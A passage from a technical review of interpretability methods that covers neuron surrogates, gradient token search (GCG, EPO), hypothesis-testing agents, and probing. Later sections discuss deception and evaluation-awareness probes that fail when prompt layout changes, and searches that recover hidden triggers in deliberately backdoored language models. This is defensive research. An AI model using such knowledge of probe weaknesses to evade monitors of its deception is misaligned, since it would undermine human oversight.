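| V4, activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, suppress | Below 5th percentile | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V1, activate | Above 95th percentile | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, suppress | Below 5th percentile | 56.6% | 23.5% |

The 95th percentile is a less demanding threshold than it sounds, because 60,000 of the 1.2 million photographs lie above it, while the descriptions came from the top 15. Passing it also doesn't show that a description is specific to its neuron. A stricter baseline would use images generated from another neuron's description. Lad and colleagues have indirect evidence about specificity. For each pair of neurons, they measured how similar the activity evoked by the two neurons' preferred photographs was, then did the same for the images generated from the descriptions.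 The two sets of similarities correlated at 0.49 in V4 and 0.25 in V1, so the descriptions preserve some of the differences between neurons but lose many of them, particularly in V1.

The surrogate predicted all of these figures, and no monkey saw the generated images. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons that the surrogate predicted well, which excluded almost half of the recorded V4 neurons. They point out that the surrogate's image network, the two Google models and the photographs all depend heavily on ImageNet or similar images, so the parts of the system may agree for reasons unrelated to the neuron. In its favour, the V4 surrogate uses an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the kind of network that controlled real neurons best.

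### When an artificial network needs a surrogate

A search on an artificial neuron needs no surrogate, because the experimenter can compute the neuron's exact response and gradient. The search does rely on an approximation when its score comes from a model of the network, most commonly from a feature of a sparse autoencoder. The feature's value can be computed exactly, but it is only useful if the autoencoder describes the layer's response accurately, and the autoencoder was trained on a limited range of inputs. An optimised input can put the layer into a state that the autoencoder reconstructs badly. A high feature value is then weak evidence about the network, just as a high predicted response can be weak evidence about a neuron.

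This is easier to check than in a brain, because the layer's true response is available for every input. The experimenter can compare it with the autoencoder's reconstruction and discard inputs whose error is much larger than usual, or add the error to the objective as a penalty. Even when the error is small, showing that the network uses the feature still requires an intervention inside the network. Training a second autoencoder from a different random start would give a check like *NeuroVolve*'s, but only for features that both autoencoders learn.

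## Finding text that activates a language model's features

A search for text can't follow the gradient in small steps the way an image search can. Pixels and latent codes can change by any amount, but a prompt is a list of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which has no token halfway between "cat" and "dog".

Researchers have tried two ways around this. One is token search, which replaces one token at a time and uses the gradient to choose which replacements to try. The other is to use an agent, a language model that generates a hypothesis about what a component responds to, writes texts to test it, and revises it based on the component's responses.

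### What a gradient reveals about a token

A language model looks up each token's vector, called its embedding, in a table. A search could use gradient ascent to find a vector that strongly activates a feature, then pick the token with the nearest embedding. Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) point out in *Fluent dreaming for language models* that this token can give a low response even if the vector gave a high one. They also note that Gumbel-softmax, the approximation that DEXTER uses to choose words for image prompts, had failed in an earlier search for text that activates BERT.

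The gradient can instead rank the available tokens. If **e**ₐ is the embedding of the current token and **e**_b that of a possible replacement, the response should change by about

Δ ≈ (**e**_b − **e**ₐ) · ∇s

One backward pass gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. But a gradient is reliable only for small steps, and a replacement covers the whole distance between two tokens at once. Suppose the response changes by 4*u* − 5*u*² as *u* goes from 0 (the current token) to 1 (the replacement). The slope at the start is 4, so the estimate is a rise of 4, but the response falls by 1.

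In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) measured how rough these estimates are for 50 sparse autoencoder features of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They tried replacements from the gradient's top 1,024 candidates. Those that raised the feature's response came almost evenly from all ranks, although the top ranks produced a disproportionate number of the largest gains. They also drew replacements from the model's own predictions of likely tokens, and many that helped had poor gradient ranks. The ones the gradient undervalued most were mostly punctuation and formatting. The gradient can therefore supply a shortlist, but the search has to run the model on each candidate to find out whether it helps.

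### Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 method for attacking language models, makes such a shortlist, tests a sample of it and keeps the best replacement. Its prompts are usually gibberish. Thompson and colleagues extended it into Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), which also rewards fluent text. EPO scores a prompt *t* as

L_λ(t) = s(t) − λH(t)

Here *s*(*t*) is the component's response and *H*(*t*) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln *p* over the prompt's tokens, where *p* is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the preceding ones. Predictable text has a low cross-entropy. Stretches of 12 tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, have a mean cross-entropy of 3.7 with a standard deviation of 1.1. A prompt would have a cross-entropy of 3.7 if the model gave every token a probability of about 1 in 40.

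The right weight λ differs between components, so EPO searches with eight weights at once, from 0.1 to 10:

1. It starts with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, it uses the gradient of the score to shortlist 512 tokens at every position.
3. It makes 32 copies of each prompt and replaces one token in each copy, choosing the position and the replacement at random from the shortlists.
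4. It runs the model on all 256 copies. For each of the eight weights, the copy with the best score goes into the next round, and one copy can win several places.
5. Every 30 rounds, it discards all the prompts except one and rebuilds the population from that one, which helps it escape dead ends.

After 300 rounds, the search has tested 76,800 prompts, which takes about 200 seconds on one graphics processor. It returns a trade-off curve, made up of the prompts for which no other prompt found is both more fluent and more activating. Three prompts that EPO found for a neuron in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, an open language model, show how the weight selects among them:

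| Prompt | Response | Cross-entropy | Score, λ = 0.1 | Score, λ = 0.5 | Score, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 2.66 | 3.64 | 2.30 | 0.84 | **−0.98** |
| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 3.30 | 4.61 | 2.84 | **0.99** | −1.31 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 4.59 | 7.35 | **3.85** | 0.91 | −2.76 |

The best prompt is different at each weight. Comparing the prompts along the curve also helps with interpretation, because anything that persists from the fluent end to the gibberish end, such as the final "m" here, is probably important for activating the neuron.

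### Sixty searches on one neuron

Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times on another Pythia neuron, which responds to phrases that introduce examples. It responded to "for example", "i.e.", the Spanish "ejemplo" and misspellings such as "exmaple". Some of the strongest prompts combined several of these, as in "ie for example", which suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from separate detectors. Hardly anyone would write that combination, so a scan of ordinary text would probably miss it.

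The neuron's responses above 5 almost always came from phrases about examples, but many unrelated prompts produced responses up to 5. A search for the highest response can miss these prompts.

The results depended heavily on the random start, with the strongest response in a run ranging from 2.4 to 10.2. EPO changes one token at a time, so it works poorly when an important word consists of two tokens. Replacing only the first may make the text less fluent without raising the response. For the same reason, EPO never recovered a hidden trigger phrase of two or more tokens in later tests by other researchers.

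EPO's advantage over a scan of existing text also depends on how fluent the prompts have to be. For the "example" neuron, at a cross-entropy of 4, EPO's prompts produced responses 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million tokens of the Pile did. Thompson and colleagues also searched for prompts that push a layer's response vector in a random direction, testing 50 directions in each of seven layers. EPO did best when any prompt was allowed, but when they kept only prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, a scan of 100 million tokens did slightly better.

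### ContextBench

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) provides a standard test for such searches. It includes 205 sparse autoencoder features from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, chosen to differ in how often they activate, how many different words activate them, and whether they respond to single tokens or whole passages. Each method's entry is the text that activates the feature most strongly among those with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. The lower limit excludes text that merely repeats a word, because such text is highly predictable.

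They also added two ways for EPO to change several tokens at once:

- **EPO-Assist** shows its current prompts to GPT-4o every 50 rounds and asks for new variations, which then compete with the rest.
- **EPO-Inpainting** uses LLaDA, a text diffusion model that can fill gaps anywhere in a passage. Every 15 rounds, it fixes the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random quarter of the others, and LLaDA rewrites the rest.

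The comparison included GPT-4o on its own, given a description of the feature and the dataset examples that activate it most. The table shows how often each method in the first column produced a stronger response than the other methods.

| Method | Against GPT-4o | Against top dataset examples | Against plain EPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 82.1% | 68.8% | 6.3% |
| EPO | 97.3% | 95.1% | – |
| EPO-Assist | 98.7% | 94.9% | 57.0% |
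| EPO-Inpainting | 98.6% | 96.9% | 60.0% |

The lead over GPT-4o and the dataset examples is large, but the win rates cover only the 102 features from Gemma, according to the appendix, which repeats them with confidence intervals. GPT-4o produced text in the allowed range for only 75 of those features. It is also an old model, and it never saw how the feature responded to its texts, while EPO tested thousands of prompts, so the result may reflect the value of feedback more than the value of gradients.

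The cross-entropy limit of 9 is also lenient. The "selection poker" prompt, at 7.35, would count as fluent, though different models give somewhat different values. The lead shrinks when the goal is a high average response over the whole text rather than a high peak at one token. By average response, EPO beat GPT-4o on 75.5% of features and the dataset examples on 67.3%, while EPO-Inpainting only matched the dataset examples.

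The two additions to EPO brought smaller gains. EPO-Inpainting had a 60% win rate over plain EPO, with a confidence interval of 50.5% to 69.6%, so its advantage could be negligible.

The search also corrected a misleading label on Neuronpedia, a public website about features. The label didn't match what mainly activates the feature, the number "1". GPT-4o followed the label and produced texts that activated the feature only weakly, while the EPO searches, which didn't use the label, found specific texts that activated it strongly. For another feature, the dataset examples suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but the searches got stronger responses with famous people from the past.

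### How much fluency matters

Graham and colleagues argue that fluent inputs are more revealing and more likely to occur in practice. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether fluency makes prompts easier to interpret. Three raters, one of them from the research team, scored prompts for 60 features from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches the dataset examples). Adding a fluency penalty to GCG did not significantly change the ratings, and larger penalties limited how strongly the features responded. Prompts that produced stronger responses were generally easier to interpret, even when they were gibberish (correlation 0.645).

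The raters had already seen an explanation of each feature, so they were recognising a pattern in the gibberish, which is easier than finding it unaided. Even so, fluency seems to matter less for identifying the tokens that activate a feature than for determining whether ordinary text would activate it.

The same researchers compared token searches on 486 features by response alone. GCG beat EPO on 63.2% of them, the reverse of the result in *ContextBench*, where GCG's prompts rarely counted as fluent. GCG did better here because it ran six independent searches for the strongest response, while EPO divided its search along the trade-off curve. The researchers' own method, ADAPT, beat EPO on 78.6% of the features. It first builds prompts by repeatedly adding likely tokens and keeping the best results, then improves them by replacing tokens, using both gradients and the model's predictions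 to choose replacements. It also keeps separate groups of prompts so that the search doesn't narrow too early to variants of one successful prompt.

A token search can also drive two features at once. Cardoso and colleagues maximised (*s*₁^0.1 + *s*₂^0.1)^10, which strongly favours balanced responses from the two features. Responses of 10 and 0 score 10, while responses of 5 and 5 score 5,120. For one feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, the search found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. The search failed for some pairs, particularly when each feature responds only to its own few tokens.

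### Agents that test hypotheses

People usually label a feature by showing a language model the texts that most activate the feature and asking what those texts have in common. The label can sound convincing and still be wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all, because it responds to the Dart programming language. Another feature, labelled as third-person singular verbs, responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

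An agent runs this kind of test itself and uses the result to improve the label. The pipeline that Lad and colleagues used on monkey neurons does not include this step.

MAIA, which Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, did this for image networks. A language model that could also read images wrote short programs to run its experiments. According to *AnyBottle* (2026), which uses a version of MAIA, the model's main tools let it retrieve the photographs that activate a neuron most, generate images from a description, edit images and measure the neuron's response. The model could, for example, remove the collar from a picture of a dog to see whether the neuron was responding to the collar.

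Such experiments can be expensive and don't always produce an answer. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reports that running MAIA on 100 neurons cost about $65 for one network and $116 for another. For around 10 neurons in the first network and 20 in the second, MAIA produced a description only on a second attempt.

### InterpAgent

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, applied the idea to text. One part of their system, InterpAgent, looks for features that respond differently to different groups of prompts, such as Spanish and other languages. Another part explains a chosen feature:

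1. It starts with one or more hypotheses, usually drawn from the texts that activate the feature most.
2. For each hypothesis, it writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, and records the responses.
3. It scores the hypothesis on seven measures. Two compare the feature's responses to activating and non-activating texts, one compares the meaning of the hypothesis with the texts, and four rely on a language model's judgement.
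4. It ranks the competing hypotheses on each measure and averages the ranks.
5. It looks at where the hypotheses did badly and writes new ones.

If two quite different hypotheses do about equally well, InterpAgent reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic. It did this for a feature that seemed to respond to code and equations as well as to scientific writing.

The original label for one feature was expressions of knowledge and understanding about technology and troubleshooting. All four revised labels mentioned informal French, which the original had missed.

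Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised label ranked above the original for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini as the agent, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. If all the labels were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance, because each original was compared with the best labels from four rounds of revision. With Claude, the original ranked first 16.7% of the time and the labels from the four rounds did so 16.7%, 21.7%, 21.7% and 23.3% of the time. These rates are close to the 20% expected by chance, and the sample was only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original ranked first 36.6% of the time, more than twice the average for a single round of revision.

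The French case shows that revision can correct a label, but the win rates don't show that it usually does. Comparing the original and final labels directly, on texts not used in the revisions, would be more informative.

### DAFI

*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that describes both what activates a feature and what the feature does. DAFI writes three hypotheses: one about which inputs activate the feature, one about which outputs become more likely when the feature is strengthened inside the model, and one about how the two are connected. It then revises whichever hypothesis fails its test, for up to ten rounds.

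To test the input hypothesis, a language model writes texts that should activate the feature and closely related texts that shouldn't. *A* is the share of the first kind that activate it, and *B* is the share of the second kind that don't. The Input score is their harmonic mean:

S = 2AB / (A + B)

A hypothesis that is too broad lowers *A*, and one that is too narrow lowers *B*. Suppose a feature responds to cats. The hypothesis "animals" lowers *A* because texts about dogs won't activate the feature, while "Siamese cats" lowers *B* because texts about other cats will activate it. If *A* is 0.9 and *B* is 0.6, the score is 0.72, but the hypothesis would fail because DAFI requires both *A* and *B* to be at least 0.8.

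On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI's average Input score was 91.4%, compared with 78.3% for *SAGE* (2025), an earlier agent that tests only input hypotheses. On outputs, DAFI scored 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for a method that describes the tokens an intervention promotes without revising the description. Claude Code, a general-purpose agent from Anthropic, reached 94.0% on inputs and 54.8% on outputs when it had no budget limit, though on only 25 features. It used about 13.3 million tokens per feature, compared with DAFI's 0.76 million, so DAFI's main advantage over a general agent in finding what activates a feature may be that it uses fewer tokens.

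DAFI can also start without dataset examples. It inserts each token in the vocabulary into a short template such as "The {token}" and records which ones activate the feature. With this method, DAFI reached an Input score of 88.5% after revision, compared with 91.4% when it started with examples from Neuronpedia. For a single feature, the method processed 87% less text than a dataset scan would.

Of 215 features with well-supported hypotheses about both what activates them and how they affect the model's output, only 29.3% had the same meaning in both. For example, one feature responds to mentions of tourism, and strengthening it makes destinations such as Malibu and Kauai more likely. Even a perfect search over inputs would reveal only what activates the feature.

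### Which scores to trust

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent using Claude Opus 4.1 and found that its apparent success was hard to interpret. The agent studied attention heads, which move information between positions in a text, and other components that earlier researchers had linked to particular tasks. For each of six tasks, another language model judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

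The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than the same model given a fixed set of experimental results and asked for an explanation in one pass. The agent ran an average of 14.2 experiments per component and designed many of them sensibly. Haklay and colleagues point out that a score based only on the final answer does not measure this experimental work.

The published explanations were not a reliable standard either. Earlier researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but the head attended most to that token in only 42% of 150 new examples.

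Claude could also list the components of one well-known circuit and their roles without any experimental data. To test how much this prior knowledge mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the experimental results with shuffled versions of them. Accuracy hardly changed until the shuffled share passed 70%, then fell sharply. Claude therefore did use the evidence, though prior knowledge may have helped it stay accurate under moderate noise.

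One proposed measure needs no published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The agent's groupings scored better than random ones on this measure, but they beat the one-pass groupings on only two of the five tasks.

Haklay and colleagues' study casts the most doubt on InterpAgent's gain over one-pass labels, which was already weak because of the number of revised labels in each comparison. The doubt is indirect because the study didn't examine sparse autoencoder features, and its one-pass baseline was given more evidence than InterpAgent's was.

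Memorised labels are less of a problem for DAFI's Input score, because it depends on measured responses rather than agreement with published labels. A memorised label would still have to predict what activates the feature. But a language model writes the test texts from the hypothesis, so easy tests can raise the score. DAFI also revises its hypotheses to do well on the same measure that Liu and colleagues use to compare it with other systems.

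The other two scores depend partly on a language model's judgements. A second model agreed with 87.1% of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs and 80.4% of those on the connection between inputs and outputs. Two researchers also rated that connection for 40 features, and their ratings correlated with DAFI's scores at about 0.8. These results are reasonable support for the model's judgements, but not for the choice of test texts.

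*SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) uses a better safeguard. Its agents receive a concept and have to find the matching feature by writing texts and reading the responses. The benchmark then scores their choice on texts the agents never see.

### What each approach can miss

EPO found "exmaple" and "ie for example" without anyone suspecting that such strings mattered. An agent could have tested them only if it had thought of them. An agent also has to express its hypothesis in words, which may be impossible for some components. Even the strongest prompts for one early Pythia neuron were a puzzling mixture of list numbers, words like "modules" and the word "depending".

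Agents can also misidentify a feature that responds to a few words that usually accompany a concept. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) examined features that had ranked highly as candidates for representing reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, 30–78% of them got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. An agent that tested such a feature with ordinary passages of reasoning would probably include those tokens and conclude that it had found a reasoning feature. To discover the mistake, it would have to put the same tokens in text that contained no reasoning.

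A token search has the opposite weakness, because it finds strings that activate a feature but doesn't determine what they have in common or which similar strings fail to activate it. It also concentrates on the strongest activations, while an agent can test whether weaker ones follow the same rule.

DAFI combines some of the strengths of both approaches by trying single tokens in templates. This can reveal a token that nobody suspected, and the agent can then test why that token activates the feature. But a template that varies one token at a time would miss a combination such as "ie for example". An agent could find such combinations if it started with the prompts from a token search. EPO-Assist does something similar, but it asks GPT-4o only for more prompts, not for a testable hypothesis.

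## Comparison with probing and with examples from a dataset

In all the searches described so far, the researcher chooses a component and tries to find out what makes it respond. In probing, one of the most widely used ways to study language models, the researcher instead chooses a property, such as whether a word is a noun, and tests whether a component's responses reveal it. A simpler alternative to both is to look at the dataset examples that activate the component most.

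### What a probe establishes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that represents each word in a sentence by a vector **h**. They used sentences in which every word already had one of 45 part-of-speech tags. The simplest probe multiplies the vector by a table of weights *A*, adds constants *b*, and turns the resulting 45 scores into probabilities:

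P(tag) = softmax(*A***h** + *b*)

Training adjusts *A* and *b* to make the correct tags more probable and leaves ELMo unchanged. On sentences not used in training, this linear probe got 97.2% of the tags right.

So a probe can read a word's part of speech from ELMo's responses to sentences like these, but that doesn't mean ELMo represents grammar. Even if the vector only identifies the word, the probe can memorise that "dog" is a noun.

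Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure how much a probe can memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always be an adverb. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe has to memorise them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
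|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the second memorises so well that its accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% and 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4, compared with 26.0). They may have been more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes the word easier to identify.

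*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has only one tag in a control task, which makes memorisation the best strategy. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random tags. Its method uses a prompt in place of a separate classifier, yet scored 74.5% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. Selectivity is therefore a useful warning about a probe's capacity, but a doubtful way to rank very different methods.

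### Information that the network doesn't use

Even a probe that hasn't memorised anything may find information that is irrelevant to the network's task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with models that decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained some models only on pairs of sentences in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes still identified the tense of new sentences with 78–83% accuracy, compared with 80–83% for models trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

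Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which had been trained on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues instead trained models on the full dataset starting from random word vectors, accuracy on tense fell to 60–63%. This was still above chance, so the models had learned some of the information while training on a task that may not have needed it.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers trained to count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the responses at the objects' positions, but those responses had no causal influence on the answer. Responses at the same positions in the middle layers did influence the answer, although probes read the count from them poorly. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy would therefore have missed the layers where these responses affect the answer.

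Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, adds an intervention to probing. As *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) describes it, the researcher removes the probed information from the responses and checks whether the model gets worse at its main task. Performance has to drop more than it does when the same amount of random information is removed, and restoring the information should recover most of the performance.

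Inspecting a probe's weights is no substitute for intervening on the model. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and Sinha, 2026) splits a probe for true and false statements into sparse autoencoder features. The features that best matched the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that affected the model's behaviour. Generated inputs can't replace such an intervention either.

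### How probes fail on new data

A probe can also learn a feature that merely correlates with the property in its training data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) examined probes meant to detect whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. One probe, trained on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, labelled 98.8% of the benchmark questions as tests and none of the chat requests.

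She then had another model rewrite ordinary requests as multiple-choice questions or structured problems. The probe labelled 94.5% of these as tests. Rewriting requests in a formal academic tone had almost no effect, so the probe was responding to layout, not style.

Devbunova trained a second probe on all four combinations of purpose and layout, and the error on the rewritten requests fell to 7.2%. She concludes that the new probe learned the difference between testing and ordinary use. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the test examples came from the same four sources as the training examples, and the probe may have learned to recognise the sources. The probe also failed to label any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, although all of them are tests.

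Probes for deception have a similar problem. Researchers usually score them by AUROC, the chance that the probe gives a random deceptive example a higher score than a random honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), three of five probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data. The best score on a new dataset, AI Liar, was 0.992, but on another, Roleplaying, it was only 0.706.

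The training examples are a plausible explanation. Each honest answer was identical to a deceptive one, and only the instructions before it differed. AI Liar has the same design, whereas in Roleplaying the deception is in the answer itself. Model size may matter too, since an earlier probe on a 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.964 on Roleplaying.

Better training data can fix some of these failures. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, found that deception probes broke down when the style of the text changed, but probes trained on varied styles scored 0.979–0.983 on styles absent from their training data. But someone has to suspect which cue the probe has learned before they can apply such a fix.

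### Exposing a correlated cue

A generated input can reveal a cue that nobody suspected. A probe with a single score defines a direction **v** in a layer's responses, and its score for an image *x* is **v** · *f*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the layer's response. A search can therefore maximise the probe's score as it would the response of any other component.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for cars on 100 photographs with a car, 90 of which show a road, and 100 without a car, 10 of which show a road. If the probe learns to detect only roads, it classifies 90 photographs in each group correctly, so its accuracy is 90%, and it will do as well on new photographs from the same source.

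The photographs with the highest scores won't expose the mistake, because 90 of the 100 that show a road also contain a car. EnergyDPS would have the same problem if these photographs were representative, because it keeps images with equal responses in their natural proportions. The freedom that makes pixel searches produce unnatural images is an advantage here. A pixel search would produce a road without a car, because adding a car wouldn't raise the score.

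Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, found a real case much like this one. They trained probes for 148 kinds of object on a late layer of a ResNet-50 classifier, with 50 photographs that contained the object and 50 that didn't. To find out how much the probes relied on correlated cues, they built a deliberately wrong probe for each object:

1. They ran the ordinary probe for, say, horses on further photographs without horses, and collected 50 that it mistook for photographs of horses.
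2. They trained a second probe to tell these mistakes from other photographs without horses, so it never saw a horse.
3. They tested both probes on new photographs with and without horses.

The ordinary probes were right 81% of the time and the wrong probes 74%. Guessing would give 50%, so the wrong probes' improvement over chance was about three quarters of the ordinary probes'. The directions of the two probes had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, while those for sinks and toilets, which appear in similar rooms, had 0.44. Some of this overlap may not be spurious, because a probe might classify a cow as a horse because of its legs.

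Activation maximisation helps to identify the cue. For the ordinary car probe, it produced an image with vegetation and pieces of road, and the image for the wrong probe was similar. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then removed from the ordinary direction the part it shared with the wrong one:

**v**_new = **v** − (**v**_wrong · **v**) **v**_wrong

Both directions have length one. The image for the new direction showed the road and vegetation far less prominently.

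The photographs with the highest scores for the ordinary probe also showed roads, vegetation and buildings. But they all came from a set of photographs that contained cars, so they couldn't show how the probe would score a photograph without a car.

Activation maximisation doesn't expose every cue. Many probes for buildings gave weight to the upper corners of the image, possibly to detect sky. This was hard to see in the generated images or the top-scoring photographs, and became clear only from maps showing how much each part of a photograph added to the probe's score.

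### Searching along a probe's direction

A probe can also give a search a better target. In *ContextBench*, Graham and colleagues used ten language models trained to behave abnormally when the input contained a hidden trigger. Some, for example, answered science questions wrongly. The task was to recover the trigger knowing only the behaviour.

The searches first optimised inputs to make the output tokens of the hidden behaviour more likely, which mostly failed to recover the triggers. When the trigger was a single token, EPO found it in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. Neither found a trigger phrase of two or three tokens. For a model triggered by signs that someone was auditing it, neither produced a text that passed for a real trigger. For a model triggered by news from after a certain date, EPO's texts scored an average of 1.1 out of 10 for resemblance to such news.

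Graham and colleagues attribute the failure on longer phrases to the lack of any signal until the whole phrase is present. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token phrases, so a search can't rely on finding the right one by chance.

For the auditing model, they trained a linear probe to detect the trigger inside the network, then used EPO to maximise the probe's score instead of the output tokens. The resulting texts were much closer to the real trigger and produced the wrong answers in nearly 100% of cases. This probably worked because the probe's score rises a little with each sign of an audit, so the search can improve a text one token at a time.

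But training the probe required examples of the trigger, so the method can't discover a trigger that nobody has seen. It could help someone who has a few examples to find others, or to check what the probe has learned. For instance, a search along the direction of Devbunova's first probe would probably produce the layout of a multiple-choice test.

The improvement is also hard to measure from these figures, because the failures were in recovering the trigger, while the near-100% figure is for producing the behaviour. Some of the earlier searches also produced wrong answers without the trigger, by distracting the model with another question or task. This test was run only on the auditing model, so it is unclear whether a probe would help when the trigger is an exact phrase, since a text with half the phrase may affect the network no differently from one with none of it.

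### Generated images and top photographs

Dataset examples are the obvious baseline for generated inputs. They are easy to collect and recognise, and they show what the component responds to in practice. Their main drawback is that they can't separate the feature that causes a response from the features that usually appear with it.

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether people learn more from generated images than from photographs. Participants saw reference images that activated a channel of InceptionV1 very strongly or very weakly. These were either photographs or images generated with the 2017 Fourier method. Participants then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel strongly.

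In the first experiment, with ten participants, people chose correctly 92% of the time with photographs and 82% with generated images. Without reference images, they did little better than chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, photographs had the same advantage for both experts and lay people. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, they chose correctly 73% of the time with photographs and 65% with generated images.

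The design favours photographs in one respect, because the new images were also photographs that drew extreme responses from the channel. Participants could therefore succeed by matching whole scenes, without knowing which part of a scene the channel responded to.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) removed much of that advantage with the hidden-square task that later studies of MACO and VITAL adapted. Participants had to know which part of a photograph mattered, which is what generated images should reveal.

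The study recruited 323 people online and gave each of them one of four kinds of reference image or none. People were right 67% of the time with generated images, and 66–67% of the time with photographs, a mixture of photographs and generated images, or photographs blurred except for the most important patch. People without reference images were right 60% of the time, so even the best references helped only a little. Zimmermann and colleagues found no evidence that generated images explain the cause of a response better than photographs do.

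### Finding what the dataset lacks

Both experiments tested channels on photographs from ImageNet, where dataset examples should do well. A generated input is more useful when the important feature is rare or missing from the data. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, tested this with 12 trojans, which are hidden associations trained into an image classifier. One trojan made the network more likely to label a photograph containing a fork as a cicada. Others were triggered by a small patch, such as a smiley face, or by a change in the whole image's style, such as a wood-grain texture.

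Nine methods generated images meant to reveal each trigger. A thousand people then tried to pick the trigger from eight options. There was a separate group of 100 people for each method and another for all the methods combined. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

No single method helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best methods included two that optimised adversarial patches with an image generator, and one that used such patches to find similar natural images. The Fourier method did not convincingly succeed, and none of the methods worked in general for style changes. Images of the output neuron for the wrong label were more useful than images of inner neurons that contributed to it. The group that saw images from all nine methods did best, though not by a statistically significant margin.

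This test is demanding in some ways, but it is easier than auditing a real network because participants chose from eight options that included the right answer. Casper and colleagues also point out that trojans are usually very strong associations, so ordinary faults may be harder to find.

The argument against dataset examples is that no dataset can reveal a trigger it doesn't contain. This applies fully to the patches and styles, but less to the fork, which appears in ordinary photographs. A researcher who looked at the photographs the network wrongly labelled as cicadas might well have noticed the forks. No group in the survey saw such photographs, so the results don't show how well people would have done with them.

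### What newer methods change

The experiments that favoured photographs used the Fourier method, and generated images have improved since. MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS each did better than an older method in tests with people, but the MACO and EnergyDPS studies did not have people judge the top photographs for comparison. It is therefore still unclear whether people learn more from the new images than from photographs.

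For text, the searches in *ContextBench* activated almost every feature more strongly than the top dataset examples did. Two versions of EPO improved most for features that respond to many different words. The dataset examples activated these features only weakly, perhaps because ordinary text rarely combines enough of those words. But a stronger response doesn't make a text more informative, and *ContextBench* doesn't test whether its texts help people predict a feature's response to new text.

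| Method | What it needs | What it can find | What it can miss | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of a named property | Whether the responses reveal the property | Properties nobody named; a correlated cue that the probe has learned instead | One can read the property from the responses on data like the test data |
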